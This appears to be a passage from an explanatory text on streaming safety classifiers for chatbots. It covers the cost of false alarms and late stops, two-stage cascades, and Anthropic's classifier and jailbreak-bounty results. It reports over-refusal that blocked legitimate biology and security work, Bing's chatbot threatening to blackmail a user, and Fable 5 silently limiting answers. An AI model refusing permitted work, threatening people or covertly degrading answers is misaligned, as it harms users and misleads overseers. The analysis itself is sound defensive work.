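How strong the premise is therefore depends on where in a response false alarms occur. The main results in *SentGuard* give the share of harmless responses that each guard flagged at some point, but not where the flags occurred. The premise also assumes that users rely on unfinished answers, which none of the studies cited here measured.

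### How users react to refusals

The closest evidence comes from a study of complete replies. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person rated eight chatbot replies on seven-point scales, which gave 3,840 ratings on each scale.

The requests looked innocent, such as one for some classic jokes. The researchers assigned each participant a reason for asking, either benign (collecting jokes for a coffee-table book) or malicious (finding jokes to turn against certain groups). GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. They included a full answer and four kinds of refusal:

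- A direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that."
- A refusal that gave a reason.
- A refusal that offered related information instead.
- Partial compliance, which gave general information without the specifics and without admitting that anything was missing.

All four refusals got worse ratings than the full answer. Direct refusals did worst, particularly on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial compliance lowered every positive measure by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or an alternative fell in between.

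This gives some support to an objection to the whole argument, that part of an answer may be worth more than none. But partial compliance is a complete reply that hides the refusal, whereas a stopped answer breaks off and usually shows a notice. Users might rate the stopped answer better than a direct refusal because it contains some information, or worse because it raised their hopes. None of the studies cited here, including the one by Zheng and colleagues, compares a stop partway through with a refusal at the start.

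Zheng and colleagues' results on expectations indirectly support the premise about noticeability. The match between a reply and participants' expectations explained more of the variation in ratings than participants' assigned reason for asking did. They also cite a 2021 study by Grimes and colleagues, which found that violated expectations affect people's judgements of chatbots more than fulfilled ones do. An answer that starts well probably leads the user to expect the rest, so stopping it partway could violate expectations more than refusing at once.

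That last step is an inference, and the evidence behind it is weaker than it looks, because participants rated their satisfaction and how well the reply matched their expectations in the same survey. Someone who disliked a reply may have rated it low on both.

A service can give a reason at any point in an answer, so a stop partway through is no harder to explain than a refusal at the start. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, which found refusals without a reason especially frustrating. If a bare "content blocked" message annoys users, the operator can reword it without changing the guard's threshold.

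Participants role-playing a malicious reason for their request reacted more negatively to refusals than those role-playing a benign one, which makes the ratings harder to use as a measure of the harm from false alarms. An operator would not want to count a malicious user's annoyance as a loss. The study also could not confirm that participants stayed in their roles.

An experiment could separate the effect of timing from that of wording by blocking the same harmless answer at the start, partway through, or partway through with the text deleted, and giving the same explanation each time. Zheng and colleagues calculated that 480 participants were enough to detect small effects in their design, so a study of similar size might work here.

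### What a fragment is worth

A stop interrupts the user and withholds the rest of the answer. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) makes this distinction for video, and measures the share of harmless frames that reach the viewer. A guard that wrongly stops a video after 90% of its frames loses only 10% by this measure. Late false alarms therefore look less harmful than early ones, contrary to the argument that they are worse. But the measure does not account for the interruption itself.

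A simple comparison can include both. Let *V* be the value of the complete answer and *k* the share of that value that the user keeps from the fragment. Let *r* be the annoyance of a refusal at the start and *s* the annoyance of a stop partway through. Then

loss from a refusal at the start = *V* + *r*

loss from a stop partway through = (1 − *k*)*V* + *s*.

The stop is worse only if

*s* − *r* > *kV*.

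Stopping an answer partway is worse for the user than refusing only if the extra annoyance exceeds the value of the text the user keeps. Suppose the full answer is worth 10 points, and annoyance subtracts 1 point for a refusal and 3 for a stop. The stop is then worse only if the partial answer has less than 20% of the full answer's value.

If a false alarm cuts off a list of ten cleaning tips after the sixth, the first six are probably still useful. Half a program may be useless because it will not run. Structured output such as JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, has a similar problem, because the receiving program will usually reject the whole message if the closing bracket is missing.

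The value of a partial answer is not always proportional to its length. If a service holds 50-token chunks, the user in the household-cleaner example sees the first 100 tokens, a third of the answer, but not the warning about toxic gas, which is the part most likely to prevent an accident. The false alarm could therefore lead to harm, although a refusal at the start would have withheld the same warning.

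The tokens in a fragment usually cost little. At a hypothetical price of $15 per million output tokens, 120 wasted tokens cost less than a fifth of a cent. This matters more to a developer who loses thousands of long outputs than to someone asking about bleach, for whom the time spent rewriting the request is probably a bigger loss.

### Answers deleted in view of the user

If a service blocks an answer before showing it, the service can generate another, and the user may notice only a delay. Once text is on the screen, the user can see most corrections, but if a fallback model continues from where the text stopped, the user may see no break.

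The press report *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) describes some of the more abrupt corrections. In January 2025, when users asked the Chinese company's app about Tiananmen Square, it began to write about the 1989 massacre, then deleted the answer and replaced it with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." It did the same when asked about the suppression of the Uyghurs, after writing several paragraphs.

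These deletions were probably not false alarms under DeepSeek's own policy, since the company seems to have intended them. But they suggest that a visible deletion can damage a service's reputation even when the filter works as designed. Many users posted examples on social media, and they could see from the deletions which subjects the company did not want discussed. A refusal at the start would have revealed less, though it might also have drawn criticism.

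Reports about Microsoft's Bing chatbot from February 2023 describe the opposite failure, a flag that came too late. In The Irish Times' *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described asking the chatbot about its darkest wishes. The chatbot wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. A safety filter then appeared to delete the message and replace it with a generic error, but Roose had already read it.

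According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, Bing's chatbot threatened to blackmail and ruin Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, then deleted its messages. Lazar had recorded his screen and posted the video. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives the replacement text, which began "I am sorry, I don't know how to discuss this topic." It did not mention the threat or explain why the messages had disappeared.

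These cases show that visible deletions happen and that people notice some of them. They don't show how often guards delete harmless answers, or how much users mind a deletion compared with an ordinary refusal.

### Holding text back

If seeing the interruption is the problem, the operator can hold text until the guard has checked it. When the operator holds the whole response, a false alarm looks like a refusal at the start, apart from the wait. Holding chunks or sentences, as SentGuard does, hides only the flagged text, so the user still sees the answer stop. To hide the interruption as well, the service would have to generate a different continuation that passes the guard.

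*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines a guard's "usability loss" as both its false positives and the delay it adds. Holding text back delays all users, not just the few affected by false positives.

The outcome of that trade depends on how rare false alarms are. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested a streaming guard, SingProbe, on responses that two models wrote to requests from five mostly harmless datasets. On average, the guard flagged 0.04% of one model's responses and 0.01% of the other's. The actual false-positive rates may be slightly lower because nobody had fully checked the datasets for harmful content.

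At a rate of 0.04%, the guard wrongly stops one harmless answer in 2,500. If a service held each 300-token answer until it was complete, users would wait 7.5 seconds longer for the first words. Over 2,500 answers, that adds more than five hours of waiting to hide one interruption. The false-alarm rate could be far higher for users who often ask about chemicals or computer security, and for them the wait might be worthwhile.

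### Late catches

A service that shows text immediately may also catch harmful text only after the user has read it. Fang and colleagues regard the safety breach as complete once unsafe text appears, even if the guard later blocks the response. They assert this without measuring it. The claim is more convincing for a private address, which is harmful as soon as someone reads it, than for a long procedure that is cut off before the essential step.

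Streaming does extra harm when the guard catches a harmful response late. If the guard never flags the response, streaming makes little difference, because the user receives the whole text either way.

Lowering the false-positive rate tends to delay flags. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) measured this on the 813 unsafe responses in Qwen's timing test. It compared SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream with ToRA, a guard for models that run on the user's own computer.

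| Guard | Median detection delay, 5% false-alarm limit | Median detection delay, 1% false-alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| SingProbe | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |

For Qwen3Guard-Stream, the stricter limit let through a median of ten more tokens, or seven or eight words. Its delay may be longer partly because it waits for two unsafe tokens in a row, while ToRA acts on one. A few extra words matter little in a long set of instructions, but they could contain the one fact the guard was meant to block. If the service holds back text in 50-token chunks, the extra delay often makes no difference, because both flags fall in the same hidden chunk.

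The stricter limit can also reduce detection. At the 5% limit, ToRA caught 83.6% of the unsafe responses, Qwen3Guard-Stream 84.7% and SingProbe 71.8%. At 1%, ToRA was within 1.5 percentage points of Qwen3Guard-Stream and 11 points ahead of SingProbe. SingProbe detected the least here, but it raised fewer false alarms than ToRA on harmless BeaverTails responses and did better on another streaming benchmark.

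### A stopping rule for unfinished answers

Streaming can therefore raise the cost of both errors. The general cost rule for a single item still applies, but its two costs now depend on how far the answer has got. Let *p* be the probability that the rest of the answer is harmful, *L* the loss from wrongly stopping it now, and *H* the harm that the remaining text would add. The guard should stop the answer when

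*p* > *L*/(*L* + *H*).

With *L* = 1, the threshold is 1% if *H* is 99 and 5% if *H* is 19.

Suppose a visible interruption doubles *L*, the loss from a wrongful stop. With *H* at 99, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%, consistent with the argument for fewer false alarms. But suppose the operator also decides that the remaining text would do three times as much harm as assumed, because users can copy each step before the guard reacts. *H* is then 297, and the threshold falls to about 0.7%. A visible interruption justifies a higher threshold only if it increases *L* by a larger factor than streaming increases *H*.

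*H* tends to shrink as the answer proceeds, because less text remains and stopping cannot undo harm from what the user has already read. The table shows the threshold, assuming that harm is spread evenly through the answer and *L* stays at 1.

| Share of the answer still to come | Threshold if *H* starts at 99 | Threshold if *H* starts at 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
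| 10% | 9.2% | 34.5% |

The even spread is an assumption, though some evidence from video is consistent with it. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, 292 unsafe videos had an identifiable point where the harm began. On average, 91.6% of the chunks from that point to the end were unsafe, so stopping later would have prevented less harm. Text can be different. For example, if a recipe for a poison is useless without its last step, *H* stays high until that step and then drops to almost nothing.

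*H* also depends on whether the service can delete text it has already displayed. If it can, stopping prevents harm from text the user has received but not yet read. In the household-cleaner example, that would be most of the 154 tokens on the screen. Deletion doesn't help once a program has received the text or the user has copied it.

The loss from a wrongful stop, *L*, also falls as less of the answer remains. Suppose *L* starts at 1, half of it for the interruption and half for the missing text. With 10% of the answer left, the missing text accounts for 0.05, so *L* is 0.55. If *H* started at 99, it is now 9.9, and the threshold is about 5% instead of the 9.2% in the table. If the interruption caused no loss, *L* and *H* would shrink by the same factor and the threshold would stay at its starting value.

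A threshold that rises during the answer seems to conflict with the earlier remedy, which sets a higher threshold for early prefixes to limit false alarms when early scores are unreliable. The stopping rule assumes that *p* is accurate at every point, so an operator with poorly calibrated early scores would have to correct them before using the rule.

### The value of waiting for more text

The rule compares stopping now with never stopping, but the guard can also read a little more before it decides. Suppose the answer about cleaners has reached "Bleach and ammonia together give off a toxic gas", and the guard estimates a 10% probability that the rest is harmful. If *L* is 1 and *H* is 19, the expected loss is 0.9 (90% × 1) for stopping and 1.9 (10% × 19) for letting the answer finish, so the rule stops the answer.

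The next ten tokens will probably show whether this is a warning or advice on where to release the gas. Suppose they settle the question and would add harm of 2 if the user read them in a harmful answer. Waiting then has an expected loss of 10% × 2, or 0.2, which is much better than stopping now. If *h* is the harm in the next chunk, and that chunk will settle the question, the guard should stop immediately only when

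*p* > *L*/(*L* + *h*).

Here the threshold is 33% instead of 5%. If the service holds the next chunk while the guard checks it, *h* is zero and waiting only adds a short delay. Buffering can prevent some false alarms as well as hide flagged text, because the guard can process the end of the sentence before acting.

In practice, the next chunk may do little to settle whether a response is harmful. On WildGuardTest, *SentGuard* reports that its guard had flagged 83.5% of harmful responses after one chunk and 88.7% after two. The second chunk made a large difference on the StreamSafe benchmark, where the share rose from 54.6% to 89.8%. That chunk, about ten tokens long, may have contained the first harmful words or made earlier ones clearer.

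Existing guards wait in simple ways, such as the two-flag rule that Kavumba and colleagues adopted, or SentGuard's "uncertain" label, which lets the operator keep monitoring a prefix. Neither method compares the harm in the next chunk with the loss from a wrongful stop.

### A code assistant and a crisis-support chat

In the household-cleaner example, *H* is modest because the dangerous fact is also on the bottle, and *L* is mostly the value of the missing warning. Both can differ greatly in other services.

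A code assistant that stops partway through a function may leave the programmer with nothing usable, so *L* stays high until the last line. But half a malicious program often doesn't run either, so most of the harm may come from the final lines. In that case, *h* is small for much of the answer, and waiting to interrupt adds little harm. The assistant could hold each function until it is complete and check it as a whole. At 40 tokens a second, a 300-token function would appear after about 7.5 seconds, and a false alarm would leave no broken code on the screen. An expert might be able to finish a harmful fragment, so a service that displays code immediately cannot treat *h* as zero.

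In a crisis-support chat, a user might describe suicidal thoughts and receive a reply that discusses them directly. If a guard stops that reply after a sympathetic first sentence, the user may feel rejected and leave before seeing a helpline number. A reply that described a method of suicide could also do severe harm, so both *L* and *H* are large. The ratings in *Let Them Down Easy!* cannot be used to estimate either, because the participants were acting out assigned scenarios, not seeking help.

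Suppose the operator sets *L* at 20 and *H* at 200, which gives a threshold of about 9%. If the service replaced the stopped reply with a supportive message and a way to reach a person, *L* might fall to 5 and the threshold to about 2.4%. The guard would then stop more harmless replies, but each false alarm would do less damage, and the guard could catch more dangerous replies.

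## Two-stage checking in deployed systems

In the examples so far, one guard both finds suspicious text and decides whether to block it. A cascade divides this work between two classifiers. The first stage uses little compute and checks all traffic. It sends suspicious responses to a second stage, which is more accurate but uses more compute, and only the second stage can block them. The first stage can use a low threshold because its false alarms only trigger an extra check.

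Suppose a service produces one million responses, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Harmless responses | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| First stage sends on | 49,950 (5%) | 980 (98%) |
| Second stage blocks | about 500 (1% of those) | 931 (95% of those) |

The cascade blocks 5% × 1%, or 0.05%, of harmless responses and 98% × 95%, or about 93%, of harmful ones. It misses about 69 of every 1,000 harmful responses. Of those, 20 never reach the second stage, so improving that stage would not catch them.

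The main saving is in computation. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per response, the second costs *c*₂, and the first sends on a share *q* of traffic, then

average cost per response = *c*₁ + *qc*₂.

In the example, *q* is about 5.1%. If the first stage takes 2% as much compute as the second, the cascade takes about 7% as much as running the second stage on everything. An operator could use some of the saved compute for a better second stage.

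### When both stages make the same mistake

The 1% in the table is the second stage's false-positive rate on the harmless responses that the first stage flagged. Those responses are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so a developer cannot measure the second stage's rate on ordinary traffic and multiply it by 5%.

Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless responses and the second would flag 1% if it ran alone. If their errors were unrelated, the cascade would block 0.05% of harmless responses, or 500 in a million. But if the first stage also flagged every harmless response that the second would flag, the cascade would block 1%, or 10,000 in a million. This could happen if both stages had learned from the same examples to treat "bleach" and "toxic gas" as signs of danger.

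Shared misses have less effect on the overall detection rate. If the first stage alone would miss 2% of harmful responses and the second alone would miss 5%, the cascade detects 93% when they miss different responses and 95% when the second stage would also miss everything the first one misses. The cascade cannot detect more than the weaker stage would alone.

### A second check in the middle of an answer

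In the earlier example, the chat model writes a 300-token answer about household cleaners at 40 tokens a second. If the first stage flags the answer at token 120 and the second stage takes 0.3 seconds to decide, the model can write another 12 tokens in that time. The service has to either hold back those tokens, which creates a pause, or show them before the second stage has decided.

If 5% of responses need the second check and each check causes a 0.3-second pause, the average delay is 15 milliseconds per response. Most users would never notice it, but someone who often asks about chemicals might see many pauses.

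A second stage that starts work only after a flag might also have to process the entire input before it can judge the response, and that input can be long. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 19,300 input tokens and 607 output tokens in a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Anthropic's Claude.ai.

### Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, now mainly of historical interest, are an early, well-documented example of guards built for streaming. They are named after their "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted topics from which a language model generates training examples.

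The system had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Either could block an exchange on its own, so the system was not a cascade, and the two classifiers' false alarms could add up, like those of repeated checks.

The response classifier gives a score after every token, predicting whether the complete response will be harmful. Leaving out a term that keeps the classifier close to ordinary language modelling, its training loss is

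loss = sum over all prefixes of −log(probability given to the correct label of the full response).

Early in training, Sharma and colleagues computed the probability from the classifier's current score. They then moved gradually to the highest score so far in the answer, because a service cannot undo the decision to stop an answer.

Suppose a harmless response gets scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at three successive tokens. If the loss uses each token's own score, it is about 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.2, or 1.5. If it uses the highest score so far, the third token also counts as 0.7, and the loss rises to about 2.5. Using the highest score therefore penalizes a brief false alarm more heavily.

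The prototype was built to be hard to defeat. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten test questions about weapons. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. That is good evidence of robustness, but the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a service to operate.

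The test also uncovered a software error in streaming that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. At 40 tokens a second, that is more than three seconds of text, and no improvement in the classifier would have prevented it.

For the later version, Sharma and colleagues used a narrower policy, limited to chemical weapons, and a much longer list of harmless topics. The list includes the properties and safe storage of household chemicals, which would cover the advice about bleach. They also set the thresholds to detect as many attacks as possible within fixed limits on false positives.

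This version refused over 95% of the attack attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and increased computation by 23.7%.

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 more refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the paper, describes the increase as not statistically significant. But if both systems produced the same responses, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals. The 95% confidence interval for their contribution would then be about 0.2% to 0.6%, which excludes zero.

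Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the response classifier acted in time. They cut each flagged response at the token where the service would have stopped it, and had a language model judge whether the text before that point was already harmful. It was in 117 of about 10,000 attack attempts (1.17%).

### Constitutional Classifiers++ in January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes Anthropic made to this design. The first was to use an "exchange classifier", which judges the response together with the prompt. "Use 200 grams and leave it overnight" could be part of a bread recipe or instructions for making a poison, and a classifier that reads only the response cannot distinguish the two. An exchange classifier checks the prompt first, then re-evaluates the growing response in that context.

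The exchange classifier required 50% more computation than the previous system, so Anthropic next put it in a cascade. A smaller classifier, using about a third as much computation as the main one, checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the main classifier. This works out to 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the computation needed to run the main classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, so the best way to save more was to reduce the computation it used.

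The final system therefore uses a probe as its first stage. The probe multiplies the chat model's internal states by learned weights and adds up the results to score each token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this kind of probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

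#### Training the probe for a stream

Because the training labels describe whole exchanges, ordinary training would raise the probe's score on harmless openings that often lead to harmful responses, which is the problem discussed earlier.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a weight in the training loss:

weight of a token = e^(score/*τ*) / sum of e^(score/*τ*) over all tokens.

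The scores are log-odds, so a positive score means "probably harmful". *τ* controls how strongly the loss favours high scores. With *τ* = 1, as in the paper, a token with a score of 3 has about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3.

The loss gives almost no weight to the low-scoring opening of a harmful response, so the probe can score it as harmless without much penalty. In a harmless response, a single high score dominates the loss. This weighting suits streaming, where one false flag is enough to stop an answer.

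The probe also smooths its scores, using a 16-token window in training. At 40 tokens a second, that is 0.4 seconds of text. Much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through.

#### Combining the probe with a second classifier

In the final system, a suspicious exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The decision then depends on both scores:

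final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The second classifier's score therefore does not automatically override the probe's. If the probe gives a score of 4 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.85, which still leans towards harmful. Whether the system blocks the exchange depends on the final threshold.

Combining scores works best when the two classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. But they measured this on attempted attacks, so the result is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

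Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 flags, close to the figures for harmless responses in the opening example.

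#### How much each change contributed

The table compares the four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Computation, relative to the previous system | Refusal rate on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
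| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but little of that drop came from the cascade. Their own version of the older design, with separate classifiers, already refused only 0.073%, and the final system refuses more than either of the two systems immediately before it. The clear benefit of the probe cascade is how little computation it adds, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports as about 1%.

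The evidence on robustness is weaker than the rates suggest because the counts are small. If the final system were only as robust as the separate classifiers, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding one or none of the 14 total vulnerabilities in it. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

The two-classifier cascade shows why a developer cannot estimate the overall refusal rate by multiplying the two stages' flag rates. Anthropic set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when run alone, and the first stage sent it about 10% of traffic. If the two stages' flags were unrelated, the cascade would refuse about 0.01%, but the reported rate is 0.036%. Some of the difference may come from correct flags, which both stages should raise, and from differences between WildChat and Claude.ai traffic. Shared false alarms could account for the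 rest.

### What a production refusal rate means

A production refusal rate counts every flag, right or wrong. With *b*, *D* and *F* as before,

refusal rate = *bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*.

Suppose 0.02% of a service's traffic is harmful under the policy and the guard catches 90% of it. Correct flags account for 0.018% of traffic. If the guard refuses 0.05% of all traffic, the false-positive rate is about 0.032%. If no traffic were harmful, the false-positive rate would be 0.05%, so a low refusal rate guarantees a low average false-positive rate.

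The United Nations University article *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* takes the 0.38% of additional refusals from 2025 to mean that the guard wrongly flagged about 1 in 260 legitimate queries. That would be true only if every additional refusal was a mistake. Anthropic would need people to review a sample of the flagged exchanges to find the share that were mistakes.

The detection rate and the 0.05% come from different data. Production traffic has no labels and may contain very few attacks, so Cunningham and colleagues measured detection on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to break the system. They counted an attack as stopped if the guard flagged the exchange at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, and acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeed. An operator therefore cannot get an accurate precision for live traffic by putting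 these two rates into the formula.

The two figures also use different units, since the 0.38% from 2025 is an increase per conversation and the 0.05% from 2026 is a share of queries. One conversation can contain many queries, so the same guard would have a higher rate per conversation than per query.

#### Narrow policies and specialist users

These low rates also depend on a narrow policy. The classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most users never raise those subjects. A guard that also covered harassment, self-harm and medical advice would have to judge far more borderline text.

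Sharma and colleagues' improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic when the policy covered all four kinds of weapon, more than four times the 0.38-point rise under the chemical-weapons policy. The comparison is rough, and the two policies may also have differed in other ways.

Even under a narrow policy, specialists can face many more false alarms than other users. The chemical-weapons classifiers gave these results on harmless chemistry questions:

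- They blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat that the chat model had not already refused.
- They flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions.
- They flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems.

The guard would rarely block answers for a student revising for an exam, but it might wrongly block one in four for a research chemist. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some of the errors came from misinterpreting the chemistry.

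The 2026 system could have a similar gap. If 1% of queries came from specialists and they received all the flags, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean a 5% rate for them.

### Cyber and biology classifiers in 2026

Anthropic used much broader classifiers when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Flagged requests go to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

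This per-session figure can't be compared directly with 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests. If each request had an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of sessions with 20 requests would have at least one flag. Like the earlier refusal rates, the per-session figure includes correct flags.

Other testers got very different rates because they sent different requests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, found refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

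The high rate in biology was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In terms of the cost rule, it gave misses a very high weight and accepted the false alarms.

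In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require knowing how many harmless requests users made and how many of the remaining flags are correct.

Whether a flag is correct also depends on Anthropic's policy. Its post distinguishes harmless requests from "dual-use" ones, which could serve either research or an attack. Blocking a nurse's question about a lab result is a false positive, but blocking a virologist's question about a pathogen is correct under the policy, even if the virologist is developing a vaccine. Because blocks of the second kind aren't counted as errors, the false-positive rate understates how often legitimate users are blocked.

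Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, describes a similar choice in cybersecurity. Because the new model is more capable, Anthropic gave its cyber classifiers a wider safety margin, so they block some requests that are probably harmless. They raise fewer false positives than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. The card's summary does not give rates for these comparisons.

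OpenAI also warns, in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, that its automated monitors may affect developers and security professionals while it adjusts them. *Cyber Safety*, part of its developer documentation, adds that the system may occasionally flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

#### Complaints from security researchers

According to press coverage, these false alarms can obstruct legitimate work. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, an article on a Russian security news site, that commercial models may refuse to analyse how an attacker could exploit a flaw, even when the product's owner has authorized the research.

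72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026) relays an October 2026 Axios report about an attack on OpenCode, an open platform. Attackers spent two days trying to break in and obtained OpenCode's keys for several AI services. According to co-founder Dax Raad, leading models helped investigate at first, but then began to block requests whenever the team uploaded possibly malicious code. OpenCode had to get special access from OpenAI to continue.

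Defenders often have to send a model the attacker's code, so a guard that judges only the text could easily mistake them for attackers. In this case, the false alarm also harmed security by slowing the response to a real attack. These reports show how serious such errors can be, but not how common they are or how many of the refusals came from a guard rather than the chat model itself.

Users can complain only about interventions they notice. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that Anthropic apologized in June 2026 because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to people suspected of trying to copy its technology. A user wrongly suspected by such a system might think the model was just bad at the task.

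### Trusted access

Trusted-access programmes give vetted users looser safeguards, which amounts to a higher threshold for that group. This follows from the cost rule, because the same request is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a group in which misuse is rarer.

Suppose a particular request about malicious code is 100 times as common among attackers' requests as among legitimate users' requests. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, the probability that this one came from an attacker is about 9%. If vetting users reduces that rate to one in 10,000, the probability falls to about 1%. An operator that blocks requests above 5% would block this one from an unvetted user and allow it from a vetted user.

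Vetting doesn't justify a higher threshold if misuse by a vetted user would do much more harm. A 5% threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If access to a stronger model made a miss 190 times as bad, the threshold would drop to about 0.5%, and the operator should block the vetted user's request too. An attacker could also steal a vetted account. Homeland Security Newswire mentions reports that unauthorized parties had gained access to restricted models.

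Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, but Anthropic relaxes some of its safeguards for vetted people and organizations. Life scientists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program. When the system card came out, Anthropic planned to offer relaxed cyber safeguards soon through a similar program.

OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity covers individuals and organizations. Individuals must verify their identity, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* also lists a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key as requirements. According to OpenAI's help page, some safeguards can still apply after approval, and approved users should contact support if the system unexpectedly blocks a clearly defensive request.

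These programmes take time to join, which is a problem for a team under attack. *Guardian false positive crisis* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, reports that several users waited weeks for OpenAI's approval. It also cites a case in which false positives blocked the verification process. The post is weak evidence of how common these problems are. It also claims that every member of a team must apply separately, but according to OpenAI's documentation, a company can request access for a whole team.

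Trusted access also does nothing for legitimate users who don't qualify. A student learning about computer security may ask the same questions as a professional but have no employer to vouch for them. The operator can reduce false alarms for that student only by improving the classifier or raising the threshold for everyone.
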